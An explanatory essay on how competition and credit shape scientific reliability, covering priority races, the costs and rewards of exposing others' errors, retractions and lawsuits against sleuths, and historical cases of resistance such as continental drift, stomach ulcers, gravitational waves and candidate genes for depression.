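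A made-up example shows how severe the penalty for wrong papers would have to be to deter haste. Suppose a careful scientist publishes two papers a year, of which 90% are right, and a hasty one publishes four, of which half are right. Each right paper earns one unit of credit. If wrong papers earned nothing, the hasty scientist would still win by 2 units to 1.8. Each wrong paper would have to lose its author about 0.11 units before the careful scientist came out ahead. If colleagues expose only one wrong paper in ten and the other nine keep their full credit, each exposure has to take away about ten units, the credit for ten right papers. The threat of criticism can deter haste, but only if critics catch a lot of mistakes or punish the few they catch very severely.

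In *Competition for Priority Harms the Reliability of Science, but Reforms Can Help* (2021), Leonid Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan modelled scientists who race for credit and choose their own sample sizes. A larger sample gives a more reliable answer but takes longer, so a competitor may publish first. When being first brought much more credit, the simulated population drifted towards small samples. The key assumption is that there is a trade-off between speed and quality, which the protein data support.

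In the same model, giving more credit to the second team reduced the damage. Making studies harder to start, as registered reports do, also helped because it discouraged teams from running many quick ones. But large rewards for negative results made samples smaller, because a tiny study that finds nothing then earns nearly as much credit as a large one. A journal that wants to publish more null results should therefore check that each one comes from a study that could have detected an effect.

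### What the race is good for

Defenders of the priority rule also use models. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a community of scientists should divide itself between a more promising approach to a problem, A, and a less promising one, B. Suppose there are ten scientists. If all ten choose A, they have a 60% chance of solving the problem. If six choose A and four choose B, the first group has a 50% chance and the second has a 30% chance. The chance that at least one group succeeds is then 65%, if the two approaches succeed or fail independently.

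If ten scientists each backed the approach more likely to succeed, all ten would choose A. Each would then have only about a 6% chance of the prize, so a scientist who wanted credit would do better to switch to approach B, which gives someone working on it alone a 10% chance. The desire for credit therefore spreads scientists across approaches without anyone having to organise it. In a later paper, *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argued that giving all the credit to the winner also sends enough people to the best approach. He reasoned that a second discovery of the same thing adds almost nothing to the benefit society gets from the first, so it should earn almost nothing.

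The case for crediting only the first team depends on its discovery being correct. In a field where about half of published claims fail to replicate, a second team that independently reaches the same answer provides valuable evidence. The Leiden team confirmed the Irvine structure without having seen it, at no extra cost. Under a strict priority rule, such a team might abandon its paper, and readers would lose a replication that had already been paid for.

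Some evidence suggests that losing a race leads scientists to take their work in different directions, as Kitcher would expect. Hill and Stein also studied teams that lost after collecting their X-ray data but before depositing a structure. These teams took about 1.4 years longer to finish than teams beaten at the last moment. They tended to add more structures and to write about what the protein does, not just its shape. They also used the winner's structure more often as a starting point for their own. This shows the benefit of prompt publication, but it makes the second structure a less independent check on the first.

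Competition plausibly speeds up discovery, but this is harder to prove. The survey answers of 11 and 17 months suggest that it has a large effect on how long research takes. In 1998, a few months after Craig Venter announced a private effort to sequence the genome within three years, the public Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, although sequencing technology was also improving. But scientists who finish sooner may simply be doing less work. In a laboratory game by Tiokhin and Maxime Derex (2019), players collected information before guessing the answer to a question. Those who could lose to a faster rival collected less information and were less accurate, and there was no evidence that they worked any harder.

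Scientists can also be quick without a race. On average, the structural genomics groups deposited their structures about seven months after collecting the data, compared with 20 months for other laboratories. They had easier proteins and usually skipped writing a paper, so the gap overstates their advantage. Still, it suggests that writing the paper needed to claim credit can delay the release of data.

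Hill and Stein suggest letting scientists compete only while the outcome is uncertain. Nobody can predict which team will crystallise a protein, so several attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. Once a team has its crystal, the remaining work mostly takes patience, and a rival adds little except pressure to finish early. Structural biologists once had an informal rule that if a team announced it had crystals, others usually left the protein alone. The rule broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and researchers now keep quiet about what they are working on.

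## What does a scientist gain or lose by exposing someone else's mistake?

Criticism can deter careless work only if somebody takes the trouble to criticise. The common defence of science assumes that rivals do this because it raises their own standing. Retraction notices give some idea of who finds the mistakes, although journals don't write them for that purpose.

### Who finds the mistakes?

*A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* (2012) covered 4,232 retraction notices, of which 17% did not identify who had called for the retraction. Among the rest, 56% mentioned some or all of the authors and 60% mentioned the journal, its editor or its publisher, so many mentioned both. Only 10% mentioned an investigation by the authors' university or employer, but the share was 38% among the 725 retractions for alleged misconduct.

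*The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* looked at retractions in clinical research, excluding cases that journals had labelled as misconduct. Authors initiated 40% of these retractions, and 31% of the notices had no named initiator. An analysis of 2,046 notices, cited in *Potential Issues in Mandating a Disclosure of Institutional Investigation in Retraction Notices*, found that 53% had no named initiator.

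None of these counts has a category for competitors, and a notice that names the authors rarely explains what made them recheck their work. In July 2023 the *American Economic Review* published a retraction notice for a 2022 study of French dividend taxes. The notice began "The authors are retracting the paper", but other researchers had found undocumented changes in the study's computer code, according to Retraction Watch's *Econ study retracted after researchers find ‘undocumented alterations in the code’* (2023). They said the flaws drove the main findings, while one author said the flaws had no major effect. Anyone counting notices would attribute this retraction to the authors.

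In February 2026, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop published *An analysis of PubPeer comments on highly-cited retracted articles* on her blog, deevybee. She took the 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals had retracted between 2021 and 2025, and checked whether anyone had criticised them on PubPeer before the retraction, so she didn't have to rely on the wording of the retraction notices. She found earlier criticism of 58% of the papers, though she had expected 10% to 20%. The ten most prolific commenters with a stable name or pseudonym were the first to comment on 27% of the papers.

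A critic pointed out that a comment posted before a retraction did not necessarily cause it. Bishop agreed and changed the title of her post, which had mentioned PubPeer's "role". Highly cited papers also attract more scrutiny, so the share with earlier public concerns is probably lower among ordinary papers. Still, outsiders had publicly raised concerns about most of these influential papers before the journals acted.

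Many of the commenters are not rivals of the scientists they criticise. Undark's *The Rise of the Science Sleuths* (2024) describes Patrick, a financial adviser who taught himself to spot tampered images. He posts under a pseudonym, partly to protect his finance work and partly because he thought authors would not take a non-scientist seriously. Elisabeth Bik, who found the 782 papers with duplicated images, told Retraction Watch that she started because somebody had plagiarised her own work. She went on to screen thousands of papers by people she had never competed with.

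### An economist checks an economist

Rivals sometimes find serious problems. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, studied a programme that took Italian managers to American firms in the 1950s. Giorcelli compared participating firms with others that a budget cut had excluded, and concluded that the trips improved performance for at least fifteen years.

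Davide Cantoni, an economist in Munich, checked Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* against the historical literature and the archives it cites. In a published comment, Cantoni (2026) reported that the programme was substantially smaller than the paper claimed and showed no sign of being limited to five provinces. He could not locate the records of the participating firms. Giorcelli responded with images of documents from the 1950s, and Cantoni found that several had features of digital typesetting.

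The *American Economic Review* began investigating in early 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026). It hired a font specialist, who concluded that nine of ten images contained at least some digital-era text and that someone had probably replaced text in the tenth. The editor also checked two images against their original sources, and neither matched. These details come from the retraction notice, as reported in the Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026). The journal retracted the paper on 1 December 2026 because its editor had lost confidence in the findings. Giorcelli contests the retraction.

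The journal opened an inquiry about six years after the paper appeared in January 2019, and the inquiry took almost two more years. Few critics do as well as Cantoni did. The journal accepted the criticism, paid for an expert and published Cantoni's comment as a ten-page article in the same issue as the retraction.

### The checker's sum

Suppose a scientist is deciding whether to spend a month checking a colleague's paper. Checking pays if

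q × d × (a × B − r) > c.

Here q is the chance that the paper is wrong, and d is the chance that the checker finds the flaw if there is one. a is the chance that an editor or another adjudicator accepts the criticism, and B is the credit the checker then receives. The checker loses r to retaliation for going public, whether or not anyone accepts the criticism. The checker must first spend c on checking the paper, and gets nothing back if it is sound.

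Some illustrative numbers, not estimates, show how the terms interact. Let the unit be a month's work, so that c = 1, and let q and d both be 0.5, B be 10 and r be 1. If editors accept 30% of valid criticisms, the expected gain is 0.25 × (3 − 1) = 0.5, which is less than the month it cost, so the checker loses 0.5. If they accept 80%, the gain is 0.25 × (8 − 1) = 1.75, and the checker comes out 0.75 ahead. The break-even point is 50%. The other terms matter too:

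| Illustrative case | Checker's net payoff, in months of work |
|---|---|
| Starting point (a = 0.3) | −0.5 |
| Editors accept more criticism (a = 0.8) | +0.75 |
| Credit doubles (B = 20) | +0.25 |
| Checking takes a quarter of the time (c = 0.25) | +0.25 |
| Retaliation triples (r = 3) | −1 |

Scientists who come across a flaw by accident face a different decision, because they have already spent c. At the starting point, going public would gain them 3 − 1 = 2 on average, so they should speak up even though looking for the flaw would not have been worthwhile. This fits David Hull's observation that scientists mostly trace an error when their own work goes wrong. It also means that errors nobody stumbles on can stay hidden, even in a field full of ambitious people. If r exceeds a × B, even someone who knows of a flaw is better off keeping quiet.

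This comparison of gains and losses leaves out the satisfaction of getting the science right, which probably motivates many sleuths. It also leaves out the harm a false accusation does to the accuser and the accused, which is a good reason for editors not to accept every complaint.

### The cost of looking

Some checks take very little time. At a minute per paper, Bik spent about 340 hours checking all 20,621 papers, or 26 minutes for each problem she found, not counting her co-authors' work or the months of writing to journals. When a check is this quick, a low q hardly matters.

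Other checks can take almost as little work when the data are available. On 29 October 2025 the *BMJ* published a trial of stem cells for heart patients, with the data set online. Three days later Bishop noticed that 127 of the 396 participants in the file were 65 or older, although the trial was meant only for people under 65. The next day another sleuth, Nick Brown, found repeating patterns in the data. Bishop gives these dates in an open letter on deevybee, in which Bishop and ten others say they regard the patterns as evidence of fabrication. The lead author had promised an audit.

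Most critics don't have that advantage. The SCORE researchers could get the original data for only 24% of the 600 papers they tried, even with a large project behind them, and a lone critic whom the authors see as hostile would probably do worse. Withholding the data raises c and lowers d, and both changes make checking less attractive. Cantoni had to work from archives, which takes far longer than reading a file of code. That may partly explain why the dividend-tax paper lasted ten months and the Italian one nearly eight years.

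### Will a journal print the criticism?

A scientist who finds a flaw in a paper usually wants to publish the critique in the same journal, where the paper's readers are. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* examined the rules at 330 leading journals, 15 in each of 22 fields. Only 207 of them (63%) accepted critiques of papers they had published. Many of these limited the length of critiques and the time to submit them, with medians of 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication. The strictest limits were 175 words and two weeks.

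A quarter of the deadlines were longer than 26 weeks, but even those would rule out much serious checking. A replication takes months to plan and run, and critics who discover a problem only when they try to build on a paper may be years too late. In *Unjustified Restrictions on Letters to the Editor* (2005), the statistician Douglas Altman complained that such rules act as a "statute of limitations" that protects authors from criticism of their methods after an arbitrary period.

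The same study sampled 2,066 research articles from 2018 in journals that accept critiques and found that only 39 (1.9%) had received one. By comparison, about half of the papers in the SCORE sample failed to replicate. The two samples cover different fields, and some of the 2,066 articles may have drawn criticism elsewhere, but a gap that large suggests that most weak papers never receive a critique in their own journal.

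Authors rarely concede when a critique does appear. They replied to 44 of the 58 critiques, and in 41 of those replies they said that their conclusions stood. Some were surely right. But a critic who expects the author to deny any mistake, and the editor to print both sides and do nothing more, can't count on much credit.

Critics can also be right about a flaw and still get nothing. In March 2024 *Nature* published a study of how sexual selection shapes the songs of male zebra finches. Retraction Watch's *Critics of birdsong study fight to be named in Nature’s retraction* reports that Martin Bulla, an ornithologist in Prague, and two colleagues sent the journal a comment that August. They had calculated that one pair of artificial songs used in the experiments was reliable only 59% of the time and another only 79%. *Nature* rejected the comment after two rounds of review, in which the referees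 saw merit in some of its points and had reservations about others.

In spring 2026 the authors retracted the paper because those song pairs were unreliable; their own figures, 35% and 75%, were worse than the critics had estimated. Todd Roberts, the corresponding author, said the critics had prompted the team to check the pairs. Bulla asked the journal to say so in the notice. A senior editor replied that the retraction was due to "[s]omething else entirely" and that a redraft, with new reviews and the authors' agreement, was not practical. Bulla's group had found the flaw about twenty months before the retraction, but this is not recorded in the notice or in a published comment.

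Bik had similar trouble with her far larger study of the 20,621 papers. Journals rejected it four or five times before she and her co-authors posted it as a preprint, a paper made public without peer review. Referees did not believe that anyone could check so many papers at a minute each, so the team took that detail out. The referees also asked, reasonably, for her error rates, but she had no established standard to measure them against.

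### Retaliation

Bik told Retraction Watch that hostile posts on social media sometimes tag her family, and that critics write to the organisers of events where she is due to speak and call her fraudulent. People have also gone through all of her own papers. They found one figure in which her team had cut out a group and left a trace of a line. The team corrected the figure using the original data. She accepts this scrutiny as fair but feels sorry for her co-authors. It may be good for science, but expecting it gives scientists another reason not to criticise other people's papers.

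Publicity can be unwelcome. Many journals now credit sleuths in their notices, but in April 2026 one sleuth called it "ethical editorial malpractice" when a journal did so in a correction, according to a Retraction Watch headline. Some critics would fight for this credit, as Bulla did, but it exposes others to the people they have annoyed.

The best-known case of retaliation by lawsuit involves Data Colada, a blog by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons. In 2023 they published evidence that someone had tampered with data in several studies by Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor who studied dishonesty. Gino denies fabricating data and sued Harvard and the three bloggers that year.

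In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed all of Francesca Gino's claims against the Data Colada bloggers, The Harvard Crimson reported. The judge rejected the defamation claims and held that Gino had alleged no facts suggesting that the bloggers and Harvard had agreed to defame her, according to Poets&Quants' *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino’s Defamation Claims Against Harvard, Data Colada* (2024).

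The bloggers won, but only after about a year as defendants. While they waited, they explained on their blog, Data Colada, that a win could lead to an appeal and a loss to discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents. *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (Byrne, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the judge ruled that Gino did not have to pay their legal costs, which left the bill with the bloggers and whoever had helped them pay it. In the checker's sum, a and B were both high for them, but r was still large.

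Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. In November 2026, a month before the trial was due, the judge ruled for the university on her eight remaining claims (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has since asked the judge to reconsider one of them, for breach of contract, in a motion that concerns only Harvard (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

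Scientists may be deterred from criticizing a paper even if they think a lawsuit is unlikely, and they may overestimate the risk, as they do the risk of losing a race to publish. One failed lawsuit doesn't show that critics are often sued, but a junior researcher without tenure, savings or a well-known blog may reasonably decide that the risk isn't worth it.

### What the accused stands to lose

If exposure damages a career badly enough, a few active critics might keep many scientists careful. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) compared scientists who were first author on a retracted paper with scholars who had worked on similar subjects and whose reputations had been growing similarly. After a retraction, the first authors' reputations fell significantly behind. The study found no such effect on their co-authors, their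 institutions or papers on related topics.

The result for related papers conflicts with the 5% to 10% fall in citations that Azoulay's team found in biomedicine, so the damage to a field is uncertain. There is better evidence of damage to the person mainly responsible, and deterrence depends on that person being penalized. But this penalty does little to encourage co-authors to check each other's work, since they seem to lose little if they don't. Co-authors can check most easily because they can often see the raw data.

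But exposure is probably too rare to be much of a deterrent. Journals have retracted fewer than a quarter of the papers Bik reported to them, and most faulty papers have nobody like her to report them.

Heavier penalties could make up for rare detection, but they also give the accused more reason to fight the accusation. A scientist who faces a small correction may just send the editor the right figure, but one who could lose a professorship has good reason to hire lawyers, which raises r for the critic and slows the adjudicator. Treating people who report their own errors more mildly avoids this problem. Lu's team found that authors who reported their own errors did not lose citations to their earlier work, which may help explain why authors initiate so many retractions for honest error.

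### Paying people to check

Several schemes try to change what a checker gains or loses. The University of Bern's ERROR programme, which started in 2024, is modelled on bug bounties, which software companies pay to people who report security holes. It pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check an influential paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are. The flat fee covers c even if the paper is sound. In the illustrative sum, a fee worth one month's work would turn the loss of 0.5 into a gain of 0.5, even if editors behaved as before.

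Authors have to agree to the check and receive a smaller payment for taking part. Their cooperation gives the reviewer access to the data and makes retaliation less likely. But the need for consent makes ERROR better suited to finding honest mistakes than fraud, because anyone who had invented data would presumably refuse.

Other schemes reward checking regardless of the result. SCORE gave its volunteers co-authorship even when the finding they checked held up, so they did not have to guess which papers were wrong. Specialist outlets such as the *Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* make it easier to publish a critique, but an article there probably brings less credit than one in the journal that published the original. If a rises to 0.9 and B falls to 3, the checker in the example loses about 0.58, slightly more than before.

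Sleuths can sometimes earn much more by going to court. Sholto David sued the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, a Harvard affiliate, which agreed to pay $15 million to settle. David will receive $2.63 million of that as the whistleblower, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientific sleuthing*. US law entitles whistleblowers to a share of what the government recovers from people who misuse its money. A sleuth therefore can't collect for exposing an honest mistake, or misconduct in work the government didn't fund. Most sleuths are still unpaid.

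Bik won the Einstein Foundation Award in 2024 and gave the prize money to Retraction Watch's parent organisation to set up a fund for other sleuths. That organisation won the foundation's institutional award in December 2026, Retraction Watch reported. A few sleuths now do this work as a job. Nick Wise, whose searches have led to more than 850 retractions, now works for the publisher Taylor & Francis, according to Retraction Watch's *Meet the scientific sleuths* (2018), a list the site keeps up to date. Because he has a salary, Wise does not need to win credit for each error, and because he works for the publisher, he does not have to persuade a stranger to open the complaint.

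## How long do wrong theories last when the leaders of a field defend them?

To correct a mistaken theory, researchers across a field have to change their minds, including senior people who built careers on the theory and now referee papers by those who doubt it. Nobody can retract a theory the way a journal retracts a paper, and replication may not expose the mistake.

### Why a field may not notice

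The American historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of this problem in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used "paradigm" to mean an achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that a scientific community takes as its model for choosing questions and judging answers. Most research consists of solving puzzles within the paradigm. When a measurement disagrees with it, scientists usually assume that somebody made a mistake or that an explanation will turn up, and usually one does. Kuhn called the disagreements that persist anomalies. If they accumulate, or if one blocks work that many people care about, the field enters a crisis and its members start to consider alternatives. Kuhn thought that scientists never drop a paradigm until they have another to replace it, and that evidence alone can't force the change because the two camps disagree about which problems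 matter and what would count as solving them.

If Kuhn was right, competition for reputation catches mistakes within a paradigm much better than mistakes in the paradigm itself. David Hull expected scientists to earn credit by showing that a rival was wrong. But in Kuhn's account, a scientist whose result contradicts what everyone believes tends to look incompetent, like a carpenter who blames his tools. Rivals therefore have good reason to attack each other's solutions but little reason to attack the assumptions they share.

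Max Planck, the physicist who founded quantum theory, thought argument rarely settles disputes over theories. He wrote in his autobiography that a new truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" familiar with it. Kuhn quoted the remark and added that Copernicus's theory won few converts for almost a century after his death.

The sociologist Bernard Barber complained in *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961) that scholars had studied religious opposition to science far more than opposition from scientists. He attributed scientists' resistance partly to existing theories and methods, and partly to social causes such as seniority, rival schools and distrust of outsiders. In one example, a committee of the British Association rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that was missing his name, because it took the paper for the work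 of a crank. The committee found merit in the paper once it learned who had written it.

### Do older scientists hold out longer?

Planck's remark implies that a new theory takes about a generation to win, and that young scientists accept it first. Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in *Planck's Principle* (1978), using British scientists' reactions to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). The great majority accepted evolution within ten years, and their age made no difference to how quickly they did so. The few who still rejected it after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it, so Planck was partly right about the last holdouts. These results cover only the claim that species evolve, and biologists disputed natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how they evolve, into the twentieth century.

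Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, also tested whether age predicted which economic historians accepted cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study the past. Year of birth explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance.

The theory that continents move met fierce resistance, and its acceptance fit Planck's pattern even less. The sociologist Peter Messeri (1988) used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to date when each accepted it. Those who had done so by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than colleagues who had not. The gap shrank and then reversed after 1966, when opinion swung towards the theory. Messeri argued that supporting a widely rejected theory can ruin a young scientist's career but not a senior one's, and that young scientists adopt the theory faster once it is respectable.

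Younger researchers seem more willing to try new ideas in ordinary research. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* analyzed the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 and found that papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Teams with a young first author and an experienced last author, usually the head of the laboratory, were the most likely to do so.

The tests on Darwin, cliometrics and moving continents covered only ideas that won a large following, so they would have missed any good idea that senior scientists permanently suppressed.

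### When an eminent scientist dies

Even if old scientists change their minds as readily as young ones, a dominant figure may discourage others from entering a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined what happened to areas of biomedicine after a leading scientist died. They began with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, chosen for large grants, heavy citation, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Between 1975 and 2003, 452 of them died while still active, at a median age of 61.

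They took the papers that each of the 452 had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. For each paper, an algorithm compared titles, abstracts and subject keywords to find closely related articles by any author. They treated each resulting cluster as a subfield, for a total of 3,076.

Subfields grow and shrink even when no star dies, so Azoulay and colleagues needed a comparison. For each paper by a star who had died, they looked for papers from the same journal and year by a living star of similar age, with similar numbers of authors and citations. They built subfields around those papers in the same way, which gave 31,142 control subfields. Publication trends in the two groups diverged only after the death.

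The dead scientists' former co-authors had written about 11% of the papers in these subfields. Relative to the controls, the co-authors' output fell by 20.7%, while everyone else's rose by 8.6%. Total output rose by about 5%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The extra papers were unusually likely to be among the most highly cited of their year. Most came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and rarely cited the dead star.

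Few of the stars seem to have been in a position to block outsiders' grants or papers themselves. Only three of the 452 had sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. The growth came mostly in subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist, so Azoulay and colleagues think that the prospect of challenging such a person was enough to keep outsiders away. Fewer outsiders entered if the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, held much of the funding or formed a close-knit group, although some of these differences were not statistically significant.

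The study is weaker evidence for Planck's view than its title suggests. The newcomers did not generally overturn what the star had believed, and they published correspondingly less in other subfields. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, so old people clinging to old ideas can't be the main cause. The study does show that a leader can affect who works on a subject, and so who is there to notice a mistake.

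### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and then moved apart. He cited matching fossils, rocks and traces of past climates on opposite sides of the oceans. Most geologists, especially Americans, rejected the idea, and it became the accepted view only in the late 1960s.

Geologists debated several possible causes of continental drift in the 1920s. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, therefore rejects the usual explanation that they dismissed Wegener's theory because he could not say what moved the continents. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that heat from radioactivity stirs slow currents in the rock beneath the crust, which drag the continents along. Geologists now accept a version of this, but nobody could observe the currents then, so it was reasonable to want more evidence.

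Oreskes traces American geologists' hostility to continental drift to three commitments they already held. They thought a good scientist weighs several hypotheses at once, while Wegener seemed to have chosen a theory first, then collected support for it. Drift also conflicted with their model of how the crust floats, which had made very accurate predictions across the United States. And they reconstructed the past by assuming that it resembled the present, which was much harder if whole continents had changed climate. In 1933 two American geologists proposed that narrow land bridges, since sunk, explained the fossils. The only evidence for most of the bridges was the fossils themselves, but the idea satisfied most of their colleagues, and the debate lapsed for two decades.

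British physicists who studied magnetism in rocks reopened the debate over continental drift in the 1950s. Their samples showed that either the continents or the Earth's magnetic poles had moved, and comparisons between India and Australia suggested that the continents had. The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of currents in the mantle and suggested that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Molten rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field reverses from time to time, so if Hess was right, the sea floor should have parallel stripes of alternating magnetism on both sides of a ridge.

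The US Navy had paid for surveys of the sea floor for military reasons, and scientists had used the data to confirm the magnetic stripes by 1966. Within two years, others had worked out how whole plates of crust move. The physicist James Trefil estimates that geologists changed their minds in less than five years once the data arrived. He also points out that they did not adopt Wegener's theory as it stood, because some of its claims are false, such as the claim that the continents' average height increases over time. The critics of 1925 were right about some details, but their mistake about the main point lasted some forty years.

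### Stomach ulcers

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed peptic ulcers, sores in the stomach or the gut just below it, on acid and stress. A bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most of them. Researchers had seen bacteria in ulcers as early as 1875, but the idea that bacteria caused ulcers disappeared.

Many writers blame one influential study. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined samples from 1,180 people and found no bacteria, because he used a stain that doesn't show this kind, even though he cited an earlier paper that had warned about the stain. Philosophers of science took the episode to show how a single widely read error can sidetrack a field.

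Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology*, checked how much support the bacterial theory still had before Palmer challenged it. They searched 162 English-language articles on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a variant of it. Researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory, which was broadly right, because of valid criticism of its details. Early supporters had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their findings. One popular version placed the infection in the teeth and tonsils, but removing them did not cure ulcers. Meanwhile, cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion did help patients.

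In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, rediscovered the bacteria by accident in a stomach sample during routine work. Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined him two years later. Thagard (1997) reports in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* that some thirty attempts to grow the organism failed before a culture left in the incubator over the long Easter weekend of 1982 grew. In a study of 100 patients, all 13 with an ulcer below the stomach carried the bacteria. The Australian Gastroenterology Society accepted 59 of the 67 reports submitted for its next meeting, but rejected Marshall's.

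*The Lancet* published the study in 1984. *Delayed Gratification*, an article on the theory's slow acceptance, reports that gastroenterologists scoffed at the theory, while microbiologists, who had no settled view about the stomach, started looking for the organism themselves. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria that year and developed an inflamed stomach, but no ulcer.

Treatment trials settled the dispute. Acid-reducing drugs relieved ulcers without curing them, whereas killing the bacteria cured about 90% of ulcers just below the stomach. The trials were an outcome check, a test that settles a claim without relying on anyone's opinion, and sceptical doctors could repeat it on their own patients. In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics, ten years after the *Lancet* paper. But doctors had nearly abandoned the bacterial theory by 1943, so they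 treated the wrong cause for about half a century.

### When a failed check proves nothing

People can check outcomes only if they agree on what success looks like. In *Changing Order* (1985), the British sociologist Harry Collins drew a general argument from a case in which they did not. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. He had hung large aluminium cylinders in Maryland and near Chicago, and cylinders at the two sites sometimes vibrated at the same moment. Other physicists calculated that waves this strong would require the galaxy to lose mass at an implausible rate. By the mid-1970s several groups had built similar detectors and found nothing.

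Weber could reply that his critics' detectors were worse than his. Physicists could judge a detector only by whether it gave the right answer, but they needed a good detector to find out whether there were strong gravitational waves to detect. Collins called this problem the experimenters' regress. It doesn't arise with a laser, because people can check whether it burns a hole. Collins interviewed the physicists and found that they disagreed about which experiments were competent, and that they judged one another partly by personality, reputation and the size of the laboratory. He concluded that social negotiation ended the dispute because the evidence could not settle it.

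The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin argued in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that Weber's critics had tested their detectors by feeding in artificial pulses of known strength, and that their method picked these up much better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real gravitational waves might have a different shape, so some critics also analysed their data with his method, and still found nothing. Weber had also made plain errors. A programming mistake had created matching signals on one of his tapes, and he reported matches with another group's detector although a mix-up over time zones meant that the recordings were more than four hours apart.

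Collins replied that choosing an artificial pulse already assumes something about what the waves are like. That is true, but Franklin has the stronger argument about Weber, because two signals four hours apart can't be the same wave under any theory. Excuses for a failed check often have consequences that others can test. Collins is right that no rule fixes how many excuses are too many. Most physicists had given up on Weber's waves by about 1975, six years after his announcement, but Weber defended them until his death in 2000. The gravitational waves that physicists first detected in 2015 were far too weak for Weber's cylinders to have registered.

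### Genes for depression

Excuses of this kind lasted longer in psychiatry. In the 1990s researchers began to look for the causes of depression in candidate genes, whose known function made a link plausible. The favourite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that common antidepressants act on. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues reported in *Science* that, among 847 young New Zealanders, those with a short version of the gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events.

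Hundreds of studies followed, many of them small. The variants that geneticists have since linked to depression typically raise the odds by 5% or less. If half of all copies of a gene carry such a variant, a study would need about 26,000 people, half of them depressed, for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase in the odds. With 850 people the chance is about 8%, hardly better than the 5% chance of a false positive. Interactions with stress are usually even harder to detect.

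Evidence against the theory appeared as early as 2009, when Neil Risch and colleagues pooled 14 studies with 14,250 participants and found that stress predicted depression but the gene did not, either alone or in combination with stress. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller (2011) reviewed a decade of psychiatric research on how candidate genes interact with life events and found that 96% of first reports were positive, compared with 27% of replication attempts. Supporters answered that many of the failures came from studies that measured stress with brief questionnaires instead of interviews. A 2011 pooled analysis of 54 studies supported their view. As with Weber's detectors, each side could attribute the other's results to poor measurement.

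The field moved on when DNA testing became cheap enough to scan the whole genome in very large groups, without choosing genes beforehand. In 2019 Richard Border, Keller and colleagues used samples of between 62,000 and 443,000 people to test 18 popular candidate genes. As a group, these genes were no more closely associated with depression than genes picked at random. The researchers also tried several measures of stress and hardship, which largely ruled out the old excuse. Their study came 16 years after the *Science* paper and ten years after Risch's analysis. By then, according to *The Atlantic*, researchers had published more than 1,000 papers on the 18 genes and depression alone.

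### Is stubbornness useful?

Some philosophers think a certain amount of resistance is good for science. Kuhn argued that it stops scientists from abandoning a paradigm at every minor difficulty and makes them work out exactly where it fails. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and discovered Neptune in 1846. They also proposed an unknown planet to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but that planet doesn't exist, and Einstein's new theory of gravity explained the orbit in 1915. Nobody could have known beforehand which of the two anomalies required a new theory.

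The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a theory of research programmes, each with a hard core of central claims and a protective belt of further assumptions that its supporters adjust when a prediction fails. He thought this legitimate as long as the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true. If they only explain failures after the event, the programme is degenerating. But Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme may recover, and he set no time limit. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that such a standard can never require anyone to abandon a programme.

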